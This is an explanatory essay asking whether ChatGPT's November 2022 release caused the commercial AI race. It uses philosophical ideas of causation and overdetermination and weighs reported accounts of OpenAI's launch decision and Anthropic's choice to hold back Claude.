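# The release of ChatGPT and whether the commercial AI race would have happened anyway

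## What happened in November 2022 and what "overdetermined" means

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary written language. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022. Over the following months, investors put large sums into similar products, and Google, Microsoft and other firms brought out rivals. A commercial AI race was under way, in which firms competed to build and sell more capable general-purpose AI, and each sped up or spent more because of the others.

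It is debatable how much of the commercial AI race ChatGPT caused. OpenAI's decision to release it may have changed the course of the technology, or several firms may already have had similar technology, and one of them would soon have started the same race. People who lean towards the second view often call the race "overdetermined". The word comes from the philosophy of causation, where it has a narrower meaning than in conversation, and the difference affects what we can conclude about 2022.

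### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020. A large language model is a neural network (a very large set of simple linked calculations) that learns from text to predict the next word. During training, the network predicts the next word of a passage, and an automatic procedure then adjusts its parameters, the numbers that govern its calculations, to make the right word slightly more likely next time. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com, 2025). After enough training on books, websites and encyclopaedia entries, such a model can continue almost any text, so it can translate, summarise and write.

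A bare language model continues text rather than doing what someone asks. If it receives a question, it may simply add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023) that OpenAI found it tricky to get GPT-3 to produce exactly what a user wanted. The company addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, in January 2022 (Weights & Biases, *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue*).

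OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT and described its training. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a "reward model", a second model that estimates how well people would rate a given reply. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to earn higher scores from the reward model. This method mostly changes how a model uses what it has already learned from text, rather than adding new knowledge, and it doesn't guarantee that the replies are true. OpenAI warned in the same post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

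ChatGPT was built on a model in the GPT-3.5 series, the successors to GPT-3, that had finished training in early 2022. By the launch on 30 November, that model was most of a year old, and OpenAI had already released one product made with the same training method. The launch mainly gave the public a new way to use technology that already existed.

Until then, people had used OpenAI's text models chiefly through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a programmer's code send text to a model and receive text back. Programmers built products on the API, and everyone else used the models only through those products. ChatGPT was a web page with a text box, free to anyone who opened an account. Because it worked as a dialogue, users could ask follow-up questions or object to an answer without learning how to phrase a prompt. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series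 as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered the launch together with that of davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model for developers that also used RLHF. The two closely related models came out at nearly the same time, and the one with the chat window became a household name. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that day called language interfaces "probably the next best thing" until neural ones arrive.

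According to Kahn, a million people had tried ChatGPT within five days, while Facebook took ten months to reach a million users. The often-repeated figure of 100 million monthly users in January 2023, about two months after launch, is an outside estimate by analysts at the bank UBS. HISTORY.com reports that TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram about two and a half years. A Pew Research Center poll found that 14 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT by March 2023. By June 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users.

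### Overdetermination and preemption

The claim that the race would have happened without ChatGPT is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened had some fact been different. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on such claims in 1973. In its simplest form, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Backup causes are a problem for this idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) shows with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall.

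Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and smashes it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, but nobody doubts that Suzy broke it. This is preemption, where one cause produces the event and a backup would have produced it otherwise. Now suppose that the two rocks strike together, each hard enough to break the bottle alone. Neither child has the better claim to have broken it. Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, reserves the word "overdetermination" for symmetrical cases like this, where two sufficient causes both operate. His example is a firing squad in which eight bullets reach the heart at once.

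In ordinary speech, "overdetermined" means only that something would have happened anyway, whether two causes produced it together or one acted before the other could. People who use the word about ChatGPT are suggesting the second case, that another company was already on course to set off the race when OpenAI did. If so, the race is a case of preemption. "ChatGPT caused the race" and "the race would have happened without ChatGPT" can then both be true, so evidence for the second statement does not refute the first.

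The comparison with rocks fails in one respect because firms react to each other. Billy's throw is the same whether or not Suzy throws, but a firm that sees a competitor's product succeed may launch its own earlier, expand it, or build something it would never have built otherwise. The chatbots that appeared in 2023 are therefore weak evidence of what their makers would have done without ChatGPT. What a firm had built, planned or decided before 30 November 2022 is better evidence.

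Whether the AI race would have happened anyway also depends on what counts as the same event. Lewis imagines that you shoot a man on Tuesday morning while seven other gunmen are stalking him. Without you, one of them would have killed him on Wednesday evening, in a different way. Lewis thinks our standards for whether that would be the same death are vague and shift with context. He calls an event "fragile" to the extent that it could not have happened at another time or in another manner. If we treat the AI race as very fragile, defined by its exact date and participants, it depended on ChatGPT almost by definition, but if we mean only that firms compete hard over AI at some point, it depended on hardly anything. Bakaiev's (2019) master's thesis, *The (Im)possible Ways of History*, connects the overdetermination of historical events to how specifically one describes them. The philosopher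 Yemima Ben-Menahem (2016), in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning*, likewise accepts that counterfactuals depend on how events are described, but holds that once the description is fixed, they are objective claims that evidence can support or undermine.

The timing of an event can matter a good deal even if the event was going to happen anyway. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, rain in December prevents a forest from burning in January, and it burns in February instead. Most people will say that the rain delayed the fire, not that it caused it. Similarly, ChatGPT might have caused the race to start early, and an early start could have large consequences.

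These judgements can all be matters of degree. Lewis allows for causes that only change the odds. On his account, one event depends on an earlier one if it would have been less likely by a large factor without it. He also denies that there must be a hidden fact about whether a chance event would definitely have happened. For 2022, anyone can offer at most a probability, and "very likely within a year or two" is a good answer.

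### Triggers, conditions and contingency

A trigger is the event that sets off a change at a given moment, and background conditions are what made the change possible or likely. Historians' usual example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo in 1914. As Kuukkanen points out in *Philosophy of History and Historiography*, oxygen in the air was part of the total causal story of the murder and the war, but no historian would list it as an explanation. Which causes deserve mention depends on the question, so a historian asking why war came in the summer of 1914 will cite the gunman, Gavrilo Princip, while one asking why Europe was so prone to war will cite alliances and arms. Writing in Perspectives on History (2015), Yoav Tenembaum describes the view that Princip's act was the trigger of the crisis and not its real cause, so another trigger might have led to the same outcome.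 He cautions that saying the war *would* have come anyway is determinism, while saying it *might* have leaves room for chance.

In this pattern, ChatGPT is the candidate trigger, and the conditions include capable language models, a known method for making them helpful, and firms with the money and computers to run them. With these conditions in place, it may seem that any trigger would have started the race.

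In *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2009) distrusts that inference. Until recently, he writes, most historians thought of Europe in 1914 as kindling awaiting a match. He attributes much of their confidence to hindsight bias, our habit of judging an event more probable once we know it happened. Academics also earn reputations by proposing new causes for famous events, which eventually makes the events look massively overdetermined. Lebow and a colleague also interviewed politicians, diplomats and officers who had helped to end the Cold War. Nearly all of them thought it had to end when and how it did, yet nearly all insisted that the steps they took part in could easily have failed. Recollections from people inside the AI companies deserve some of the same suspicion.

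Lebow argues that if an event was overdetermined, the conditions behind it should have been apparent at the time, and people should have been able to predict it to some degree, though not its timing or particular form. Applying this test to the AI race means looking at what investors and executives expected, and paid for, before ChatGPT existed. The test is demanding, because people miss obvious things, but it is better than reasoning backwards from the outcome.

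His own account of 1914 shows how delaying an event can prevent it altogether. He sees the war as the result of three largely separate chains of events meeting, in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg, and argues that a shift of as little as two years in the Austrian or German chain might have prevented it. Whether a later launch would still have started the AI race depends on how conditions were changing. Language models were getting better every year, which supports the view that a later launch would have worked at least as well, but investors' enthusiasm is less dependable.

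"Contingent" is the usual opposite of "overdetermined". It describes an outcome that depended on particulars that could easily have gone otherwise, such as one decision or one rumour. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, treats an event as more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. A contingent event therefore need not be uncaused or random. A launch can have good reasons behind it and still be contingent, if a slightly different meeting would have postponed it. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, discuss two senses of the word that the philosopher John Beatty separated. An event may be contingent in that it might not have happened, or contingent *upon* something earlier, in that it depended on it. ChatGPT's launch could easily be contingent in the first sense without the race having been contingent upon the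 launch.

Sterelny (2016), in *Contingency and History*, compares historical cases and finds that one important source of contingency is command-and-control institutions, where a few people decide for many. Processes that run through a whole population under fairly stable institutions are a source of robustness. A handful of executives choose a launch date, so it is more contingent. Competition for a profitable market looks more robust, but it is less so if only three or four companies could afford to train a leading model, because the market then also depended on the decisions of a few people.

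Northcott (2026), in *Historical Necessity*, also defines necessity by causal sensitivity and concludes that it is always relative, a property of historical explanations rather than of history itself. On this account, the claim that the race was inevitable is incomplete unless we specify which conditions we hold fixed and which changes we consider. For example, the race might have happened without one product launch, but not if the price of computing had risen tenfold.

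### Dividing the question

Lewis notes how hard it is to say what would have happened without an entire economic depression, because removing something so large takes us too far from the actual world. It is comparatively easy to say that without this or that part of it, a particular firm would not have gone bankrupt. The AI race is a similarly sprawling event, and it too is easier to handle in pieces:

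1. Would some firm have launched a comparable chatbot?
2. When?
3. Would the public have reacted as strongly?
4. Would investors and rival firms have responded as they did?
5. Would the race have had the same leaders and the same character?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A competitor might have offered an equally good chatbot only to business customers, in which case there would have been no public craze. A craze might not have attracted investment, and investors impressed by sales to companies might have put money in without one. Timing is a separate question because "anyway" could mean three months later or three years later. And if the race had begun on schedule with a different firm in front, companies might have had different habits about what to release, to whom, and after how much testing.

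Much of the evidence concerns replaceability, which is how likely someone else was to have done the same thing, and how soon. For each company that could have taken OpenAI's place, the relevant questions are what it had developed by November 2022, what was holding it back, and whether it would have moved without ChatGPT. What was holding it back is often the most informative of these. A company that was waiting for a few more weeks of testing is a strong backup. One that had a working system but had decided against releasing it is a much weaker backup, however good the system was, unless something other than ChatGPT would have changed that decision.

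## OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT

Most of what we know about this decision comes from people who worked at OpenAI. Some gave interviews under their own names, often years later, and others talked to reporters anonymously. Two former directors also testified about it in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. The accounts broadly agree that OpenAI had a working chat model for much of 2022, put it aside in the autumn, and then prepared it for public release in about two weeks. They agree less on who made the decision and why. The reasons matter because some would have led OpenAI to launch a chatbot within months anyway, while one depended on a rumour.

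### How the chat model came about

In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT described how it began. OpenAI was already training models to follow instructions, and Schulman had worked on a separate project, WebGPT, which answered questions by searching the web. WebGPT dates from December 2021, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Schulman noticed that question answering tends to turn into conversation, because people want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs clarification. So the team decided to make the next version a chat assistant. They built it on GPT-3.5 and worked on it for most of 2022. At first it could also browse the web, but GPT-3.5 had already learned so much from text that browsing added little, so the team gave it less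 attention.

Schulman thinks chat also made the model easier to train. The people who wrote and ranked replies for RLHF found it hard to say what counted as continuing a text helpfully, but they had a much clearer idea of how a helpful robot should talk. The chat model ended up with a more consistent character and was more accurate about what it couldn't do. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. About 30 examples of the assistant explaining its limits corrected this, even for abilities the examples didn't cover.

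Patel also asked whether anyone could have built ChatGPT with the tools OpenAI sold. Schulman thought an outside developer who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 (train it further on new examples) could have come fairly close, but only after several rounds of people correcting the model's answers. He said that adding a chat window to OpenAI's newest instruction-following model would also have come fairly close, although that model was less reliable on facts. OpenAI released that model only shortly before ChatGPT, so outsiders had almost no time to try. But if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, a start-up could probably have offered a decent approximation by early 2023.

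Other accounts trace the idea to different places. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), Altman said the company had talked about building a chatbot before it opened its API, but had thought the models too weak. It then noticed developers chatting with the models on the API's test page, apparently because they enjoyed it. In Kahn's reporting, the chat interface began as a research tool, because a conversation gives a model constant feedback on whether it has done a good job. A June 2026 Reuters story, published by Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, reported that a separate group of employees was working on a "super-assistant" while Schulman worked on his chat interface. These accounts are compatible, since several people at OpenAI were heading towards a chatbot, for different reasons, well before November 2022.

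### Set aside in the autumn

The OpenAI team first gave about 50 friends and relatives access to the chatbot, and most of them didn't take to it. Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, two of the researchers, and Nick Turley, who headed the product, described the trial to The Verge. Turley emailed every tester daily to ask how they were getting on. Fedus roughly recalls that one in ten used it each day. Kim remembers two company founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

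Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, remembers a larger trial. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, he said that the company had about 200 testers and had to pay them to use the chatbot, though he may have meant a different group. In early 2023 he had told Kahn that testers weren't sure what they were supposed to talk to it about. The team later decided that the few heavy users had been a sign of lasting appeal, but in 2022 the trials gave OpenAI little reason to hurry. A chatbot that OpenAI demonstrated that year at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, had also drawn almost no interest.

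GPT-4 finished training in August. The first versions tuned to follow instructions sometimes gave amazing answers and sometimes unhinged ones, and in the excitement, Schulman told Patel, people forgot about chat for a while. That autumn, Altman and his colleagues decided to shelve the chatbot and concentrate on versions for particular fields, Forbes reported in February 2023 (quoted in Willison 2025). The Verge mentions proposed tools for meetings, writing or coding, which Schulman opposed because he wanted to keep the chatbot general. Kahn adds that OpenAI lacked the right data to train expert bots. According to Forbes, the specialised versions failed to catch on inside the company. Meanwhile, the public was taking up Stable Diffusion and similar tools, which make images from written descriptions. In November OpenAI went back to the general chatbot.

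Brockman described that return to Kahn as almost a "Hail Mary", a desperate attempt with little chance of success. So for a few months, OpenAI's leaders had a version of ChatGPT that they had decided not to pursue.

### Two weeks in November

Some weeks before the launch, OpenAI's executives spent a whole meeting on whether to release the chatbot, according to an account that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave CNBC in December 2023 (OODA Loop, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*). Lightcap took the length of the discussion as a sign of its importance, because Altman usually moves quickly from topic to topic. Some people at the meeting doubted that a chatbot was worth the company's time. OpenAI had a limited number of GPUs, the chips that run large models, and mostly saw itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. Altman wanted to just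 try it.

In February 2023, The New York Times published the first detailed account of what came next, in an article that Khaleej Times reprinted. In mid-November 2022, an executive told OpenAI staff to get a chatbot ready for free public use in two weeks. The order confused some of them, because the company had spent the year preparing GPT-4 and planned to release it in early 2023 together with a few chatbots. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after the order, so the order was given on about 17 November. The newspaper relied on current and former employees who asked not to be named, and an OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment.

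Later accounts mostly support this timetable. Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023) also puts two weeks between Altman's approval and the launch, and Kim and Fedus remember a two-week sprint for which the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Altman, however, told Stratechery that he thought the decision came shortly after Thanksgiving (24 November), when he returned from a break to find the team ready to launch within a day or so. He was probably remembering the final go-ahead and the choice of name, since he also recalls rejecting "Chat with GPT-3.5" on the spot.

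Accounts differ on who made the decision. Altman says that most people were against the launch and that he finally said "Let's do it". Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote and pushed for an early release alongside Altman. Lightcap described a debate in which Altman was an advocate. Depending on the account, one or two people would have had to think differently for the launch not to happen.

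Turley has described the team that built the prototype as volunteers from different parts of the company. In a July podcast episode (OpenAI, 2025), he said he thought work on the project had not begun a few weeks before the launch. Schulman, by contrast, remembers working on the chat assistant for most of 2022. Turley was presumably talking about the product and Schulman about the model. Kim says that much of the system existed by mid-November but that nobody had tested its security, so the team spent much of the sprint looking for ways people could misuse it. They left out chat history, although they expected users to want it, and it was the first thing users asked for. They also decided against training the model for two more weeks.

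The approaching holidays limited how long this could go on. Turley called them a "forcing function", and the podcast's host, Andrew Mayne, who had also worked at OpenAI, remembered that anything that missed a certain point in November tended to come out in February. A slightly longer argument among the executives could therefore have delayed the release by two or three months.

### Doubts and forecasts

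Mark Chen, later OpenAI's head of research, recalled on the company's podcast that on the night before the release, the company was still deciding whether to launch. He said that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, asked the chatbot ten difficult questions that night and that perhaps five of the answers were acceptable. Brockman hosted drinks for the team the same evening and predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times article quoted by the blog New Savanna (2023).

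Two months after the launch, Brockman told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." Business Insider's *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'* (2023) reported the remark at the time, so he did not develop this account years later. He, Chen and Altman all give roughly the same explanation, that they had been using GPT-4 for months and GPT-3.5 looked poor beside it. Meta's models were also discouraging examples, since BlenderBot had flopped and Galactica had lasted three days.

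Forecasts within OpenAI were low. In a poll on the company's internal message system, most employees guessed that between 10,000 and 50,000 people would use ChatGPT. The Verge reports that when somebody suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic in 2023, as quoted by Willison, that staff also ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI set its server capacity for 100,000 users. Altman has since told Stratechery that he expected the product to do well, but in January 2023 he said he would have expected about a tenth of the attention it got. Mayne recalls that Altman told the company's Christmas party in December 2022 that the excitement would die down.

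OpenAI also kept the release quiet inside the company. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that managers told staff not to present it as a product launch. Hao and Warzel found that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the release.

The low forecasts suggest that OpenAI did not set out to start a race, or even to win many customers. They also mean that the decision was easy to make and would have been easy to reverse. Executives who expect 50,000 users won't fight hard for a particular date, so one more objection might have postponed the launch. But a launch with so little at stake needs only a weak reason, and after a postponement OpenAI could soon have found another reason to go ahead.

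### What the board knew

A non-profit board had the final say over OpenAI. Three of its members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at the company and knew about the launch, but the outside directors apparently didn't. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, said in a video deposition played to the jury on 6 May 2026 that the board had learned of the launch through social media, in her case Twitter. She said she was used to the board not being informed about things.

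Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to a Reuters report published in The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. If Toner is right, the directors can only have raised this concern after the launch. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2022, said in recorded testimony covered by the same report that Altman told different people opposite things. She was describing his management in general, but her testimony is a reason to be cautious about any account of the launch that relies on Altman's word alone.

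Neither director was a neutral witness. Toner had voted to remove Altman in 2023, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. But the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't show that either woman was wrong about the launch. Their evidence is also consistent with what people at OpenAI say. Managers who saw the release as a minor research preview and didn't tell some of their safety staff about it may well not have told the board either.

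If Altman had consulted the outside directors, they might have asked for more testing, and even a short delay could have pushed the launch past the holidays. Because he did not, the decision stayed with a few executives, which, on Sterelny's account, makes an outcome more contingent. But the board would also have been no real obstacle to a launch in February or March, since Altman could have left the directors out then as well.

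### Competing accounts of the motive

The people who have explained the timing give quite different reasons.

| Account | Who gives the reason | Why OpenAI launched when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn, January 2023 | Brockman | The specialised chatbots had run into problems, so OpenAI tried the general one on the public |
| Khaleej Times, from the New York Times, February 2023 | Unnamed people with knowledge of OpenAI | Rivals might release chatbots before GPT-4, and feedback on the old model would help to improve the new one |
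| OODA Loop, from CNBC, December 2023 | Lightcap | Altman thought conversation by text was important and personal, and wanted to try it |
| The Verge, December 2024 | Fedus and Kim | Schulman and Altman wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly |
| Stratechery, 2025 | Altman | Chat and GPT-4 would be too startling if they arrived together |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Turley and Chen | The team wanted feedback from real users, and the holidays were coming |
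| Daily Sabah, from Reuters, June 2026 | Four unnamed people | Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot |
| Stratechery, September 2026 | Brockman | OpenAI needed practice at running such a service before GPT-4 |

Every named source here worked for OpenAI when interviewed. Saying that the company released ChatGPT to gather feedback, or to introduce the public to a new technology gradually, is more flattering than saying it rushed out a product because of gossip about a competitor. The unnamed sources are harder to judge because nobody outside the newsrooms knows who they are or what they stood to gain. The Reuters story also appeared while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, when their rivalry was at its most bitter and people at both companies had reason to describe past events as part of it.

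About two months after the launch, the New York Times had already reported that some executives feared being upstaged by "rival companies", though it did not say which ones. Hao reported in 2025 that a rumour of an imminent Anthropic chatbot prompted the release. The four people who spoke to Reuters later gave a similar account, in which rumours reached OpenAI in mid-November and Altman told staff to produce a chatbot as fast as they could. One recalled the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". Some of the same people may have talked to more than one reporter, so these reports cannot be counted as three independent confirmations. Still, the earliest report came before ChatGPT's commercial importance was clear, and the later ones added detail without contradicting it.

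The rumour was partly true. Anthropic had trained a chatbot, Claude, earlier in 2022, but it was not planning the release that OpenAI feared.

Most of the reasons in the table can be true together, because they explain different parts of the decision. A wish for feedback explains why OpenAI would release an unfinished chatbot, and the need to practise on a weaker model explains why it didn't wait for GPT-4. Altman worried that people who met GPT-4 through a chat window, having seen neither before, would feel they were watching a machine pass the Turing test, in which a computer has to converse well enough to be mistaken for a human. That was a reason to release the chat window first. But all these reasons applied equally in September, when OpenAI was shelving the chatbot, and none of them required a two-week deadline. The holidays explain why a project under way in November had to finish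 by the end of the month, but not why it started in the middle. The failure of the specialised bots explains why the general one was available again. Only the rumour explains the suddenness that struck employees at the time.

Although OpenAI's executives expected so few users, they could still have had reason to fear that Anthropic would get there first. OpenAI had GPT-4 almost ready and expected it to cause a sensation. A competitor's chatbot, even an unpopular one, could have made GPT-4 look like a follow-up, and preventing that took only two weeks' work on an old model. Kahn mentions another possible motive, that OpenAI was raising a large sum from investors at the time. The company says the timing was a coincidence, and no published evidence contradicts it.

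On balance, the rumour probably set the date. The other reasons made the launch acceptable to people who might otherwise have argued for waiting.

### Would OpenAI have launched soon anyway?

If that is right, the launch on 30 November seems to have depended heavily on chance, since it followed from a mistaken belief about another company's plans. Most staff who had a view opposed it, and the executives had dropped the same product a few weeks or months earlier and hesitated until the last evening. Without the rumour, or if it had arrived in December, OpenAI would probably not have launched ChatGPT in 2022.

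The decision may not have been as close as Chen's account suggests. Lebow found that people who took part in great events tend to remember their own steps as ones that could easily have failed. Chen's account of half-right answers the night before the release also makes a good story, and he told it on his employer's podcast more than two years later. The shelving of the chatbot is better evidence, because Brockman was already talking about it in early 2023.

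On the other side of the argument, OpenAI had little left to do once it decided to act. The model was ready, the interface mostly existed, and the company released the product to the public thirteen days after its leadership gave the instruction. Since OpenAI was this prepared and was watching its competitors so closely, it might have responded the same way to the next rumour or to a real launch.

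This argument is weaker than it first appears because it assumes that another prompt would have come along. Anthropic was not about to release anything, so that prompt would have had to come from a different company or from more gossip. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have been looking for an excuse to launch in 2022. GPT-3.5 was available all year, and OpenAI had a usable prototype for months but left it idle. Public excitement over image generators may have helped to revive the project, but that excitement had been building since the summer without leading OpenAI to order a launch.

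If OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in November, it would probably have released a public chatbot one to four months later, with a better model behind it, because it already planned to. The New York Times's sources said that OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 with a few chatbots. Altman, whose interests are different from theirs, also says that the original plan was to launch a chatbot with GPT-4, which he then expected in January. Reuters's sources remember the date as March and describe the plan as something that officials considered at one point. GPT-4 did come out in March. Altman thinks that launching the chatbot with GPT-4 would have caused an even bigger stir.

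The rumour therefore seems to explain why OpenAI released a chatbot a few months earlier than planned and used GPT-3.5, but not why it released one at all. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) similarly claims only that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry. The weak point in this argument is its reliance on the plan to release a chatbot in early 2023, since the same executives had changed their minds about chatbots twice in autumn 2022 and could have done so again.

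Documents from 2022 could settle much of this. The most useful would be OpenAI's release schedule from before the rumour. If it shows engineers and chips assigned to a public chatbot in early 2023, the launch was only months away, but if the chatbot was only an idea raised in meetings, a much longer delay was possible. The exact date of the executive meeting that Lightcap described would also help. If the executives had decided on a launch before they heard about Anthropic, the rumour only made them launch sooner. Messages about earlier rumours would show whether OpenAI regularly changed its plans on such news or whether Altman reacted unusually strongly this time. The trial brought Brockman's private journal and the executives' text messages into open court, and any entries or messages from the second and third weeks of November 2022 would be better evidence than interviews the same people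 gave after they knew the outcome.

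## Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president for research, resigned in late 2020 with six senior colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in early 2021. One of the founders, Benjamin Mann, explained in the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025) that safety hadn't seemed to be OpenAI's top priority. By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and a working chatbot, Claude, which it chose not to release. Because it had a similar product months before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic looks ideally placed to have started the commercial race if OpenAI hadn't. Whether it would have done so depends on why it held Claude back and what would have changed its mind.

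### What Anthropic had, and when

Accounts differ on when Anthropic developed the first version of Claude. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, says the company trained it in the spring of 2022. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, says the company finished the chatbot that summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release.

Both dates could be right. Companies train chatbots in successive versions, so Anthropic may have had a first version in the spring and a better one by late summer, when it had to decide whether to release Claude. If the dates conflict, Anthropic's is probably more reliable, because the company wrote less than a year after the event, while Perrigo was interviewing people two years later. If the spring date is right, Claude was at least six months old when ChatGPT appeared.

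OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, so it and Anthropic had similar technology at roughly the same time. Anthropic was tiny and little more than a year old, so its having the technology is good evidence that OpenAI had no monopoly on it. It is weaker evidence that any well-funded firm could have done the same, because the team that founded Anthropic had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI.

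Nobody outside the company published a test of Claude that summer, so its quality is hard to judge. Perrigo reports that Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. When Anthropic explained in March 2023 why it had started to offer Claude, it wrote that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic evidently believed that in 2022 Claude had been well ahead of anything the public could use.

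### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Singh's article *Anthropic*, published in the Indian magazine Open in November 2026, describes employees debating on the company's internal message system whether to release Claude. Those who wanted to wait worried that if people liked Claude, other companies would rush out their own chatbots with less testing, and everyone would have less time to learn how to make more powerful systems safe. Amodei shared enough of that fear to hold Claude back. In February 2026, NDTV reported, he told a podcaster that a release might have started an arms race and left too little time to build more powerful systems safely.

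Claude was still useful to Anthropic without customers. The company holds that safety research requires large models, because some dangers appear only in them and some safety methods work only on them. One such method is constitutional AI, which Mann described in his interview. A model answers a request, then checks its answer against a written principle, such as a rule against hate speech. If the answer breaks the principle, the model criticises and rewrites it, and further training teaches the model to give the improved answer straight away. A weak model can't criticise its own work well enough for this to work. Anthropic therefore had a reason to build a leading chatbot even if it never sold one. Critics quoted by Perrigo reply that building leading models adds to competitive pressure whatever the builder's motives.

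Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment in which two prisoners must each choose whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. For AI companies, betrayal means releasing early. Holding back alone is a weak strategy in this situation, because a company that waits while its competitor launches loses customers without preventing the race. Amodei drew roughly this conclusion, and told Perrigo that he wanted to change the incentives so that companies no longer faced the dilemma.

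Anthropic's explanation has become more explicit over time. In March 2023 the company wrote only that it had put safety research ahead of public release, though the passage was about not wanting to speed up AI progress, and the same post warned elsewhere about competitive races. Amodei said in 2024 and again in 2026 that the reason was fear of a race, but by then a race had begun and the decision looked far-sighted. Some evidence suggests the motive was real in 2022. A writer who discussed Anthropic's policy with Amodei in late October of that year later recalled that the policy was to build leading models for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for somebody else to move first. This is also a recollection, but it comes from outside the company and describes a conversation held before ChatGPT's release.

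### The delay as a costly signal

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and her co-authors, discusses the delay. The paper, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say. Words alone do little to show this, so the paper recommends costly signals, which it defines as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down or breaks its word.

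They list four ways to create such a cost:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, for example by building expensive testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs** fall due in the future, as with a promise to keep submitting to inspections.
- **Reducible costs** are also paid up front, but the sender can earn them back by what it does later.

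In their paper, Toner and her co-authors classed Claude's delay as an instalment cost. They praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", as quoted in *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of a New York Times article. Altman told Toner that the paper could cause problems, then told his executives that he had reprimanded her. The quarrel was one of several between Altman and the board in the weeks before it dismissed him in November 2023.

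Perrigo thinks the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei said in 2026 that the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. But both estimates are right only if Claude would have been a hit. Most of OpenAI's early testers were lukewarm about its chatbot, and Anthropic was poorly prepared to sell one. Mann recalled, without giving a date, that he had started the product team from scratch and had to persuade the whole company that it needed a product.

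The delay fits the paper's definition less well. Anthropic had made no public promise in 2022, so launching Claude would have broken no commitment. The definition concerns losses from backing down, whereas Anthropic's losses came from waiting. A better reputation later made up for some of them, since many people concerned with AI safety took the decision as proof that Anthropic was sincere. The delay therefore looks more like a reducible cost.

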